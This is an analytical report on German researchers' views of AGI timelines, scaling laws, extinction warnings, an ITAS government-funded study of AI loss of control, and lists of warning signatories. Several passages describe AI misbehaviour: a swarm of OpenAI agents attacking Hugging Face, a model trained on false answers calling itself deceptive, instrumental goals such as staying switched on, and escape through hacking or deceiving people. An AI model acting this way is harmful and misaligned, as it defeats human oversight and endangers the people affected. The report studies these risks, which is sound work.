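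Arguments from motive can also be made against the critics. Kersting, who spoke of smoke grenades, told the same panel that he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. At the end of 2023, netzpolitik.org ran an appeal against the "bullshit" around AI and asked readers for donations to keep up the fight, as the teaser on its page *Schlagwort* shows. Neither fact shows whether they were right about AI. Finding out whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms requires measurement, and several researchers have since run experiments on the question.

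## The case that human-level AI is far off or badly defined

Several of Germany's best-known AI researchers thought in 2023 that AGI was at least decades away, and some still do. Some of them argue that current methods cannot lead to AGI, and others argue that nobody can forecast something so badly defined. Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt held both views, and also thought that building AGI would be wrong.

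### A candle, a cello and a pizza

At a Science Media Center Germany briefing on 1 December 2023, Kersting told journalists that ChatGPT, which had turned one the day before, still couldn't blow out a birthday candle. He said that AGI certainly did not exist and that he did not believe anyone would reach it in the foreseeable future, because the tasks were far too difficult. Later in the briefing he said he would not see AGI, on the broadest definition, in his lifetime. He did expect a lot of progress short of that, and he thought it sensible to regulate AI and to think about "what if?" already.

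He thought more was missing than had been achieved. He began with touch, saying that AI systems could not grasp objects or change things around them, and that roboticists have great respect for how hard grasping is. An AGI would also have to play the cello and the violin, and a single system would have to do all of this, perhaps with some extra training for each skill. He said people always laugh when he tells them AI can't bake a pizza, but he advised them to think about it longer. Mathematics mattered less to him than social norms, where he saw the real difficulty as who gets to decide what a perfect world looks like.

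The briefing came shortly after OpenAI had dismissed and rehired Sam Altman, amid rumours that an OpenAI system called Q* was better at solving certain equations. Kersting called it just the next sales hit. He refused to discuss an algorithm when outsiders knew only the two symbols in its name, and said he would rather talk about Z*. He said that if the name meant Q-learning, a way of learning from rewards which action is best, plus a bit of search, that already existed in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He also compared mathematics with chess. Before machines could play chess well, people had wondered whether doing so would prove them intelligent, and now they were asking the same about solving equations.

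Kersting's oddest argument was legal. Cloning humans is illegal in Germany, and he saw no difference between doing it biologically and doing it with silicon circuits. He suggested that Germans might therefore not be allowed to pursue AGI, or at least not to achieve it, and said he would like to know what lawyers thought. They would probably be unconvinced, because the ban in Germany's Embryo Protection Act concerns embryos with the same genetic information as another human being, and a computer program has no genes. An AGI also need not be a copy of anybody. The comparison works better as a moral argument, because the cloning ban shows that a society can decide not to make something its scientists might be able to make. Holger Hoos, who wanted a ban on research aimed at AGI, used the same comparison on the panel.

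Kersting doubted that anyone could build AGI soon and objected to building it at all. He was also suspicious of the idea's origins. He linked it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and to technological posthumanism, the hope of raising people to a new form of existence, and wanted to know who would be let into this paradise. His objection to building AGI does not depend on his forecast, and it would become more urgent if AGI turned out to be close.

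### What would count as AGI?

Kersting described AGI as a system that can solve any task you think of. He concluded that it cannot exist, because many questions have no single right answer and logic limits what anyone can prove. This argument rules out a machine that knows everything, but not AGI as most people use the term, since humans face the same limits. Kersting seems to have recognized this, because he then adopted a weaker definition, a system that can do every task that a human, perhaps even the most intelligent human, can do.

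Jessica Heesen, on the same panel, said that Altman could tell *The New York Times* one day that AGI had arrived, because nobody had defined it. Two years later, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) still found no generally accepted definition of AGI and no test that would confirm its arrival. Most definitions refer to human intelligence, and psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers do not agree on what that is.

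These are good objections to anyone who announces AGI or gives a year for it, but they are a poor reason to feel safe. If AGI has no clear definition, nobody can prove whether a company has built it, and a system that breaks into other people's computers is just as dangerous whether or not it counts as AGI. A vague term also makes forecasts harder to disprove. Kersting's "not in my lifetime" could remain true because of the cello, however much AI changed in the meantime.

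### Will bigger models be enough?

The technical argument is mostly about the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that developers will eventually get general intelligence by making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. It rests on a regularity. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its developers can measure how badly it does so. Over a wide range, the error falls roughly according to a power law:

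error ≈ a × C^(−b),

where C is the computing power that goes into training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to earlier results. Suppose b is 0.05. Then ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an improvement of 11%. A thousand times the computing power improves it by 29%. Progress of this kind is expensive but predictable, so companies have been willing to pay for it.

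The formula describes only prediction error. Critics reject the further hypothesis that a low enough error brings general intelligence. They argue, in Plattform Lernende Systeme's summary, that scaling laws are correlations rather than laws of nature and seem to hold only within certain orders of magnitude. They also argue that models already use most of the good training data, and they doubt that size alone will give models causal reasoning, purposes of their own or the ability to transfer knowledge between fields. In a statement for the same publication, Kersting wrote that AI systems lack common sense, do not think logically and fail at anything new. He wanted to combine them with cognitive science and with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit logical rules.

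DFKI has published two versions of this scepticism. Its spokesman, Reinhard Karger, wrote the more philosophical one for a newspaper. *The Brain is not the Benchmark — Humans are* (Karger 2026) borrows Kant's distinction between understanding, which sorts perceptions under concepts, and reason, which draws conclusions from principles. Karger thinks AI systems have something like understanding but nothing like reason. He writes that language models "can babble, but they cannot chat," and compares the way AI systems recognise patterns to the way a fly does when it dodges a hand.

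On scaling, Karger mentions scientists who doubt that recent advances have overcome basic problems such as common sense and flexible world models. (A world model is an internal picture of how things work, which a system can use to predict what its actions will do.) Karger is quoting the international AI safety report of May 2024, not a DFKI finding. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the first signatories of the extinction statement. In the article, which isn't about extinction, Karger asks for €600 million for research to make AI output as dependable as a pocket calculator's by December 2028, in time for the next federal election campaign.

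Andreas Dengel thinks the singularity is still far away. His essay *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity* responds to Altman's announcement that "we are now in the singularity". Dengel says that Altman is a businessman as well as a researcher, and that such statements attract investment, especially before a planned stock market listing. The essay dates from August 2026 or later, so Dengel had seen recent systems when he wrote it. He says AI lacks continuous learning, a robust understanding of the world, causal thinking and a lasting memory of experience. People develop better AI, which then helps them develop the next generation, and he thinks AI that does this on its own is a long way off.

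But Dengel also writes that AI already is, or soon will be, more intelligent than humans in many respects, depending on how one looks at it. Most of his essay is about goals. He warns that an agent built for efficiency can make excellent local decisions and still push society in a bad direction. This concern is similar to the worry about badly specified goals but milder, and it doesn't depend on a singularity.

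The linguist Michael Franke gave a more concrete argument at the August 2025 briefing of Science Media Center Germany. Researchers had trained a small language model on nothing but sequences of chess moves and found that it had learned the positions on the board and the legal moves. Yet a human player would need only two or three examples to learn a newly invented piece, while the model would need almost complete retraining. Franke expected such differences to persist until researchers made deep conceptual changes, and he did not expect combining language models with symbolic methods to produce a breakthrough within two or three years.

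Thilo Hagendorff, the AI ethicist on the panel, wasn't sure that Franke was right even about the chess piece. Larger models had unexpectedly acquired the ability to learn from a few examples. His group had trained a model on false answers, such as "Berlin" for the capital of France, and then asked it about itself. It described itself as deceptive, though its training had included no examples of such descriptions. Hagendorff warned against arguing from what AI cannot do yet, because it may be able to do it in two years.

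Even if scaling alone won't produce AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is far off, because companies also change how they train models and connect them to other software. How far off AGI is would then depend on how quickly someone finds the missing ideas, which power laws can't predict. Marcus Liwicki's argument in 2023 had a similar gap. He rejected forecasts of superhuman AI by 2040 or 2045 because storage and energy had not become nearly as cheap as the forecasters assumed. That is a reason to distrust their dates, but it doesn't establish a later date.

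### A supercomputer instead of a pause

Some researchers in Germany opposed a pause because they wanted AI research to speed up and be done in public. On 29 March 2023, while the pause letter was in the news, the non-profit LAION published a petition against slowing down. LAION builds free data sets for training AI, including the one used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Japan Times (2023) traced LAION to a house on the outskirts of Hamburg owned by Christoph Schuhmann, a school physics and computer science teacher who ran the organisation with a small team of volunteers.

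*Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a public AI research facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The facility would have at least 100,000 *accelerators*, the chips that train large models, and would publish its models for anyone to use. JUWELS in Jülich, where LAION's co-founder Jenia Jitsev works, was then Germany's largest scientific supercomputer and had about 4,000 such chips (Hahn, *Open-source AI*), so the new machine would have been 25 times as large.

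Schuhmann and his co-authors called slowing down "understandable but untenable". They expected companies and states to carry on in secret while public researchers lost the means to check on them. For safety, they proposed laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where experts could study dangerous developments under democratic rules and prepare countermeasures.

The petition's supporters disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive. According to Hahn, they included Kersting, who expected no AGI in his lifetime, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the German-born head of a Swiss AI laboratory. In the biography for a conference talk, Schmidhuber (2026) says his main goal since the age of 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. Liwicki told the 2023 panel that Schmidhuber expected superhuman AI by 2040. Kersting's signature was consistent with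 his views, since someone who thinks large models lead to useful tools and not to AGI can want more of them and still oppose AGI. Smith (2023) reported in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’* that LAION's founder thought models would get more powerful anyway and that the public should keep up. Signing the petition doesn't show that someone dismissed the danger, and neither does TUM's rejection of the pause letter.

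Analytics India Magazine reported that the petition aimed for 10,000 signatures, but openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) shows 3,627 when it closed on 28 June, about a ninth of the pause letter's eventual total. The same page lists 1 June as the submission date but also states that nobody submitted the petition.

Building such a machine would also have been hard. In heise online's *Top researchers on the AI Act*, Jitsev said that a system of GPT-4's size needed one powerful computer in one place, because connections between distant sites were too slow. The Tübingen researcher Bernhard Schölkopf doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on a site. The safety plan was also a problem, because LAION wanted to publish models as powerful as it could make them, whereas biologists with high-security laboratories do not hand out their most dangerous pathogens. Nobody can recall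 a model once people have copied it, and the petition doesn't specify who would decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

### The predictions in December 2026

Forecasts about reasoning have been the least accurate. In 2023 Liwicki told journalists that language models are statistical models that simply reproduce what they have read, so one trained on many mathematics exams will eventually be able to do mathematics. No model could have read the solutions to two problems that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026, because nobody had found them before. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these the big open problems in optimization. One solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the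 most famous open problem in mathematics, also appeared that month and was found with AI.

Kersting said in 2025 that AI systems do not think logically and fail at anything new. That is no longer tenable for mathematics, and neither is Karger's claim that AI systems have nothing like reason, if reason means drawing conclusions from principles. One can still hold that the systems don't understand their proofs, but that is a claim about their inner life and no longer predicts what they will fail to do.

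In August 2025 Hoos saw no way for scaling or incremental improvement ever to give language models rigorous logical reasoning. The Hirsch proof passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Lean is the kind of symbolic tool that Hoos, Kersting and Franke wanted to combine with language models, so they were partly right about the method. But the combination worked much sooner than Franke expected, and it removed one of the main reasons for thinking AGI was far off.

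Results in programming are more mixed. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But at the 2025 briefing, Hoos complained that code from language models was often incorrect, insecure or inefficient. Quality is still a problem. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the company Cognition, grades AI-written changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison.

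Q* turned out to be more than a sales hit. Reuters reported in July 2024 that it was an earlier name for OpenAI's reasoning project, and models that reason step by step have since driven much of AI's progress in mathematics and programming. Kersting was right not to judge an algorithm that nobody outside OpenAI could examine, but he did judge it when he called it a sales hit.

Dengel's claim that people still drive AI research is harder to judge, because the situation is changing quickly. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration* that in October its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long they would take a person) they received without help, up from 23% in March. People still chose the tasks, and the agents failed to complete more than half of them without help, which fits Dengel's claim. But the success rate doubled in seven months, which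 makes it less clear that an AI that improves itself is "far" away.

Kersting's claim about hands has held up best. According to a summary of the 2026 interview *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, even Schmidhuber discusses why no robot can yet do a plumber's work, although the AI behind the screen keeps improving. Driving is a partial exception. In 2023 Hoos proposed it as a yardstick for AGI and thought the experiments in San Francisco were going badly. Driverless taxis have since become common there, but they are specialised machines that work in selected areas. It is too early to judge Kersting's forecast about his own lifetime.

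### Hands, intentions and control

Bodily skills matter much less for whether humans can control a system than for whether it matches humans. To escape control, a system has to steer towards some outcome and be good enough at something relevant, such as finding security holes or deceiving people, that nobody can stop it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face couldn't do physical tasks such as baking a pizza. Hagendorff compared human and machine intelligence to birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but by quite different mechanisms. Kersting himself had said in 2023 that AGI might do things differently from humans and that people should not define it by human abilities alone.

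The ability to do physical work matters more for extinction than for loss of control. An AI that killed everyone before capable robots existed would have no one left to run its power stations or replace its chips, so a system that planned ahead would have a reason to keep people alive. The lack of robots that can do a plumber's job is therefore some evidence against extinction in the near future, though hardly any against loss of control. Even the evidence against extinction is weaker than it looks, because an AI could pay people to do physical work or trick them into it, and a badly designed system might not plan that far ahead.

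Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who heads the Karlsruhe institute ITAS, told Hahn in 2023 that worrying about losing control to algorithms was pointless because algorithms have neither intentions nor an instinct for power. Their makers, he said, have plenty of both. He may well be right about the makers, but his objection has the same weakness as Rehak's distinction between action and behaviour, because people can lose control of a system through its behaviour, whether or not it has intentions.

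Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher in Göttingen, came closer to separating the two questions in her statement for Plattform Lernende Systeme. She considers a superintelligence that wants to destroy humanity unlikely, because AI is less than a human subject. But she counts AI's lack of predictability and control, which she describes as structural, among the real dangers. Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, holds a similar combination of views in Müller's *We’re Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*. He defends "weak AI", the old term for systems that do particular tasks without reproducing the human mind, and expects symbolic methods to survive. He also warns that highly capable systems are going into use before society has worked out how to oversee them.

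## The government-funded assessment of whether AI could escape control

In 2023, Armin Grunwald said it was pointless to worry about losing control to algorithms. The following year, researchers at ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute he heads, began to study whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity's existence. Their study was one half of "Systemic and Existential Risks of AI", a project that the federal research ministry funded in 2024 and 2025.

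Reinhard Heil led the half on loss of control. ITAS planned for his team to review the literature on uncontrollable AI, use the review to design a survey of experts, and then interview experts to check the results and relate them to Germany. ITAS also planned to commission outside opinions. It gave a partly economic justification, writing that considering risks and worries early would help AI gain public acceptance and therefore succeed commercially.

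Carsten Orwat, Lucas Staab and Alexandros Gazos worked on systemic risks. In technology assessment, a systemic risk is one that spreads through connected systems. ITAS acknowledged in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, its call for one of the outside opinions, that the term had no generally recognised definition. For example, if one bank uses a credit model that wrongly rejects people who have moved house often, those customers can go to another bank. They can't if every bank buys the same model, even though no bank is behaving worse than the first one did.

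Under the EU's AI Act, systemic risks include large cyberattacks and loss of control, and the law traces them to individual providers or users. Orwat, Staab and Gazos object to this use of the term in a 2026 conference paper on whether existential risks draw attention away from systemic ones. They focus more on failures that spread from one system to another and damage that builds up slowly. They think studying these processes could also help explain existential risks, at least where safety, security or the environment is at stake. They leave open whether the same is true for fundamental rights and democracy, but they don't want researchers to neglect either for that reason.

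The two halves overlapped more than their names suggest. In the call on interacting AI, ITAS listed loss of control among the risks and asked what stock market crashes caused by fast trading programs could teach us about AI agents. A company can switch off a few chatbots that malfunction together, but agents running a power grid might cause a blackout before anyone could stop them. The later attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI agents would have fitted this call. Another call, ITAS's *Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, covered energy, water and rebound effects, where efficiency gains lead people to use more of something.

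### Judging a future nobody can test

Technology assessors usually study a technology that exists or soon will, and work out who would gain or lose from it. Heil said in his interview with Karl von Wendt that the field avoids concrete statements about the more distant future. An AI that escapes control is therefore an awkward subject for the field.

In *AI going rogue?*, the project's main published result, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) explain how they tried to assess a risk that doesn't fit the usual method. Risk researchers normally multiply the size of a loss by its probability, but here the loss would be total and nobody can observe how often it happens. The possible futures are also too numerous to reduce to a few scenarios and assess in turn. So they judged the plausibility of stories about AI escaping control by examining the storytellers' assumptions, metaphors and omissions. German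 technology assessors call this approach "vision assessment". They treat a vision of the future as a statement that affects the present, whether or not it comes true.

In an earlier two-year ITAS project, Karsten Wendland studied whether AI systems could become conscious. Some people considered that impossible, while others claimed that conscious systems already existed and were hiding from us. Wendland told KIT, ITAS's parent university, that the aim was to "demystify" the subject.

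Analyzing visions in this way can expose a bad argument without a forecast. But people can describe real and imaginary dangers in the same excited language, so telling them apart eventually requires examining the AI systems themselves. This is presumably why ITAS also wanted a technical opinion.

### Eighty-one papers

On 27 September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of established academic publications, for papers that mentioned AI together with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", and for phrases such as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI". They got 159 results from Scopus and 74 from Web of Science, which came to 188 after they removed 45 duplicates. From the abstracts, they chose 110 papers that were in English and mainly about existential risk, then dropped 29 while reading, which left 81. At least two of the three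 researchers read each paper and recorded on a coding sheet how its author defined AI, linked it to existential risk, and handled time and probability, and which material and political conditions the author discussed. The *Full list of literature corpus* (2025) is public, so anyone can check the selection.

Bareis and colleagues found that many authors treat AI as a rival to humans. These authors measure it with the Turing test or with contests such as chess and Go, and then generalise from success in a closed game to intelligence in general. A considerable share also link loss of control to consciousness or something like it. One author expects AI to develop motives when it becomes aware of its own mortality, and another divides history at the moment when machines become self-conscious. Bareis and colleagues object that such authors assume machine consciousness. Philosophers and neuroscientists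 have disputed for decades whether more computation could produce it.

They are right about those papers, but the main argument for loss of control doesn't depend on consciousness. One of the 81 papers, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, doesn't rely on it. Dung says that dangerous systems would presumably have to beat humans in some strategically important fields, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues class this as an engineer's view of intelligence. It may be too narrow as an account of intelligence, but a system's skill at hacking is relevant to whether anyone can stop it.

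Another common assumption is runaway growth, in which AI improves itself and each improvement speeds up the next. A toy model shows what has to be true for this to happen. Say the first AI needs 12 months to build a successor that works twice as fast, and that the next doubling is no harder than the last. The steps then take

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months,

so after two years the model predicts unlimited ability, which means that some physical limit must stop the process before then. If each doubling is twice as hard as the one before, every step takes 12 months and growth is fast but steady. If each is three times as hard, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

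The dispute is largely about how quickly research gets harder. David Thorstad, whose paper Bareis and colleagues cite with approval, argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that chip improvements are slowing, and, reasonably, that believers in an intelligence explosion need much better evidence than they have. The review also includes authors who think the change could come almost without notice, and Bareis and colleagues complain that these authors don't agree on what signs to look for.

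Bareis and colleagues also object to calculated probabilities and tipping points. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Alexey Turchin puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5% and assumes that human-level AI will be an existential risk as soon as it exists. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make an author look like an "expert" and put pressure on readers to act. AlgorithmWatch similarly complained about guesses that look like measurements. However, one of the examples Bareis and colleagues give hardly fits a doomsday story. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini suggest that AI agents built on language models could reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 0.05%, which is reassuring, though the figure may be just as speculative as Turchin's.

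According to the review, almost none of the authors discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI depends. Thorstad and Leggett are exceptions. Leggett compares superintelligence to the corporate market, a machine that people have already built and that manipulates them for a return on capital. The omission is a weakness, but taking these conditions into account would not necessarily make loss of control seem less likely. A chip shortage would slow AI down, but competition between companies is also one of these conditions, and the AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" gave it as a reason why nobody can slow down alone.

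Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries", meaning problems we would rather have than our actual ones, and that policymakers need not give them priority. They would still allow speculation, which they think can free people from habits of thought, but they ask that it start from firm premises. They offer a checklist for testing it: whether the author slides from AI to AGI, whether the author presents the risk as calculable, who owns the infrastructure, and whether the author gains from the attention.

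### How much the review can show

A policymaker might reasonably expect to find the strongest arguments that a danger is real in good journals. Bareis and colleagues expected this too, and they describe what they found as somewhat disconcerting. If the peer-reviewed arguments are mostly poor, that is some evidence against the warnings, but it is weaker evidence if people with better arguments don't publish in those journals.

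Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour often publish preprints, which appear before peer review, and companies publish their own reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s (2026) reference list includes preprints on AI incidents and on protecting outside testers, Anthropic's account of attacking its own systems to find faults, and a British government paper on frontier AI. Scopus and Web of Science were not set up to collect this kind of work. Bareis and colleagues admit that the two databases miss some publications and views, but they raise this because critical scholars seem to publish elsewhere, as many safety researchers also do.

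The search terms make the problem worse. A careful experiment on whether a model resists being switched off would not have qualified unless it mentioned extinction, catastrophe or rogue AI and was mainly about existential risk. Bareis and colleagues searched for dramatic phrases, so they were bound to collect a lot of dramatic writing. They also give no counts, writing that "many" papers do one thing and "a considerable proportion" another, so a reader can't tell whether 30 or 60 of the 81 papers rely on machine consciousness. That is normal for a narrative review, in which reviewers interpret a literature without tabulating it, but it makes their claims about the whole field hard to check.

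They searched two weeks after OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason step by step, but didn't publish until early 2026. The search also missed nearly everything that people now cite about AI agents, including OpenAI's estimates of how much research its agents can do unaided, because it came out later.

They also misdescribe part of the politics. They write that close ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the centre of US policy, but Andreessen is a prominent opponent of the warnings. Anyone who groups him with the signatories will overestimate how far one set of interests is behind the warnings.

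Bareis and colleagues establish that much of the published writing on existential risk rests on weak premises. That is not enough to support their advice to policymakers, because a conclusion can be true even if many people argue for it badly. Other reviewers have not given such advice. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the risks in the academic literature into 13 categories, from control and security to irreversible changes in human society, and explicitly does not assess how plausible any of them is.

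### The survey and the technical opinion

A *Delphi survey* collects expert judgments in several rounds. The organisers send everyone the same questions, report the group's answers back without names, and let people revise their own. Suppose they ask how likely it is that people will lose control of an AI system by 2040. One expert answers 0.1% and another 30%. Both give reasons, read each other's, and answer again. Because nobody knows who said what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one. But experts may move towards the middle of the group's answers just because the others are there, and the results depend heavily on whom the organisers invite.

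Researchers elsewhere have completed a survey of this kind. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and 187 co-authors (2026) surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 AI risks by probability and severity, and judged who was most vulnerable and who was most responsible for acting. They gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if things went on as usual. But a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

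Heil's team has published nothing comparable. For the half of the project on loss of control, ITAS lists the review, several talks, the von Wendt interview and a paper on the hype around ChatGPT. It lists no final report and no results from the Delphi survey or the interviews, and it is unclear whether the survey took place.

The technical opinion might have been more useful than the review. ITAS offered up to €70,000 in its call for proposals, *Existential risk of AI*, for a report due by the end of September 2025. It told bidders to focus on the conditions for a loss of control and how far current systems already met them, and to separate verified knowledge from well-founded assumptions and conjecture. It also asked whether testing abilities one at a time made sense if the danger came from several together.

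Much of the call was about *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with quite different final goals will develop the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. ITAS asked whether this was an assumption or followed necessarily from the way advanced AI works, what evidence supported it, and whether existing AI could already develop such goals. These questions are central to the argument that AI could escape control, and they can be partly answered by experiment.

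At least one reader of the call took the warnings seriously. *Open call* (miller-max, 2025), a forum post from April 2025, advertised it as a paid chance to work towards a "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will end in catastrophe, although ITAS had not asked for a probability. ITAS expected the authors to publish their report soon after it accepted the work, but no such report appears to be public more than a year after the deadline.

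In 2026 the ministry funded a continuation on other subjects. Heil's team now studies how generative AI changes the production of knowledge, according to ITAS's *How is generative AI changing knowledge production?*, while Orwat and Staab study its use to influence and control people's behaviour, as they explain in *Generative AI and changing human behavior*. Neither plan includes loss of control. The change fits the review's advice to look at the here and now, though ITAS does not give that as the reason. The title of a September 2026 talk from Heil's project referred to both over- and under-anthropomorphising language models, so the team seems to think that people can also see too little likeness to humans in them.

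### The Bundestag's own office

The German parliament has its own advisers on such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB). ITAS has run the office under contract since 1990, according to TAB's *Assessing the impact of technology* (2025), so TAB would not have been a fully independent source of a second opinion. Its staff carry out studies for parliamentary committees and watch for technical developments at an early stage (*horizon scanning*). It is unclear whether they have ever examined loss of control.

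Austria's parliament had a paper on the existential risks of AI well before the 2023 warnings. Its technology assessors wrote the two-page *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018) after programs had beaten leading players at Go and poker, and updated it in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

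## German and Germany-based researchers who endorsed the warnings

Some professors in Germany had signed the claim before ITAS began to study it. The best record is the signature list of the May 2023 extinction statement. As of October 2024, the Center for AI Safety listed about 690 signatories, including 15 academics who gave a position in Germany. The Center tagged the first eight in this table as AI scientists.

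| Signatory | Institution | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Hutter | University of Freiburg | machine learning |
| Abhinav Valada | University of Freiburg | robotics |
| Holger Hoos | RWTH Aachen (and Leiden) | AI methods |
| Hector Geffner | RWTH Aachen | automated planning |
| Ansgar Steland | RWTH Aachen | statistics |
| André Platzer | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | software verification |
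| Sven Behnke | University of Bonn | robotics |
| Joachim Weickert | Saarland University | mathematics and computer science |
| Stefan Tai | TU Berlin | computer science |
| Martin Lercher | University of Düsseldorf | computational biology |
| Paul Rainey | Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology | evolutionary biology |
| Huw Price | University of Bonn (emeritus) | philosophy |
| Götz Neuneck | Federation of German Scientists | physics and peace research |
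| Stefan Heinemann | FOM University of Applied Sciences | ethics |
| Ronald Freytag | Berlin (no institution given) | psychology |

The 15 signatories from German research institutions make up about 2% of the 690 on the list. The University of Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton is an emeritus professor, has 15 by itself.

These counts are a poor measure of opinion, because who signed probably depended partly on who was asked. Nine of the Toronto names appear within eleven consecutive entries, which suggests that colleagues asked each other. The German names show some of the same pattern, since five of the 15 come from Aachen and Freiburg, and Hutter wrote his doctorate in Vancouver with Hoos as one of his supervisors. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the names are probably genuine. But a professor who is missing from the list may have refused to sign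 or may never have been asked.

None of the 15 listed DFKI, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems or the Technical University of Munich as an employer. None of the eight AI scientists became known for work on large language models. Behnke and Valada build robots, Geffner works on programs that plan sequences of actions, and Platzer develops methods for proving that the control software of trains and aircraft cannot steer them into a collision. This makes it somewhat harder to dismiss their support as advertising for language models, but it also means that most of them were judging a technology related to their own specialty but outside it.

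Two of the others had worried about catastrophes long before ChatGPT. Price co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012, and Neuneck has spent most of his career on nuclear arms control.

### Signatories outside German universities

Three people on the list work for German organisations outside universities. Torsten Reil is co-head of Helsing, a Munich company that makes AI for drones and fighter jets. Gregor Joeris is technical director of the software company SERgroup, and Brent Goff was then chief news anchor at DW. Reil's signature is awkward because his company makes military AI, and critics could take it as proof of the argument that the warnings are hype. However, Helsing does not sell the kind of general system that the signatories had in mind.

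German signatories who work abroad are harder to count because the Center lists employers but not nationalities. Angela Kane, the former UN disarmament chief, signed from Vienna. Jan Leike, who studied in Freiburg, signed as head of OpenAI's alignment team. There are certainly others, but they can't be reliably identified by surname.

### The other lists

The pause letter of March 2023 is much less informative. The Future of Life Institute does not list its signatories by country. Two German signatories, Hoos and Thomas Spaeing of the data protection officers' association BvD, are known because they or their organisations said they had signed. In its press release, BvD complained that nobody was planning for AI's effects on society and that auditing and risk management were missing. One could share these concerns without believing that AI might kill anyone. Kristian Kersting, who opposed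 the letter, remarked that Elon Musk had asked for a six-month pause and then had his own AI system when the six months were over.

The Statement on Superintelligence also lacks a breakdown of signatures by country, so it doesn't show how much support came from Germany. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the statement's release in October 2025, and the total later rose almost ninefold. Among the 2026 appeals, "Pacing the Frontier" was a letter for employees of mostly American AI companies, so German professors were not its intended signatories. Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, also from 2026, was an essay published under his name alone.

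A better comparison is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched in September 2025. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country will allow. It isn't an extinction warning in the strict sense, since its organisers mention disinformation and mass unemployment along with loss of control. But it attracted a different set of Germans. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes 12 current or retired professors with German posts, among several hundred names. Seven of them work in or close to computer science:

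- Martin Mauve and Martin Lercher in Düsseldorf
- Katharina Morik, formerly of TU Dortmund, a co-founder of the Lamarr Institute for machine learning
- Siegfried Stiehl, retired from Hamburg
- Gerard de Melo in Potsdam
- Vincent Heuveline in Heidelberg
- Marco Caccamo at the Technical University of Munich

The other five include a scholar of Slavic literature, so signatories did not need expertise in AI. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher in Dortmund, and Matthias Ecke, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, also signed. Can Şimşek signed as a research fellow of the Humboldt Institute (HIIG), whose blog published the attack on "killing machine" stories half a year later.

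Lercher is the only one of the 12 who had also signed the extinction statement, so the two lists together contain 26 professors with German posts. That is a tiny fraction of Germany's professors, even of those in computer science, and some of the 26 asked only for international rules.

### Hutter and the one-third rule

Hutter, who works in Freiburg and at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, has said more about what he wants done than he did by signing a one-sentence statement. He co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which appeared in *Science* in May 2024 with Bengio and Hinton listed first. The University of Oxford (2024) introduced him as the group's expert on automated machine learning, software that does part of a researcher's job, such as choosing a learning algorithm and tuning its settings.

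Hutter and his co-authors begin with a trend. Companies were tripling their spending on training the best models every year. Chips were becoming about 1.4 times more cost-effective a year, and training algorithms about 2.5 times more efficient. If all three trends continue, the effective computing power behind the best model grows each year by a factor of

3 × 1.4 × 2.5 ≈ 10.

Under the illustrative power law from the scaling debate, ten times the computing power lowers a model's prediction error by only 11%, so the calculation won't persuade anyone who thinks scaling leads nowhere. The paper doesn't claim to know where scaling leads, but it says people must take seriously the possibility of general systems that outperform humans in many critical fields within this decade or the next.

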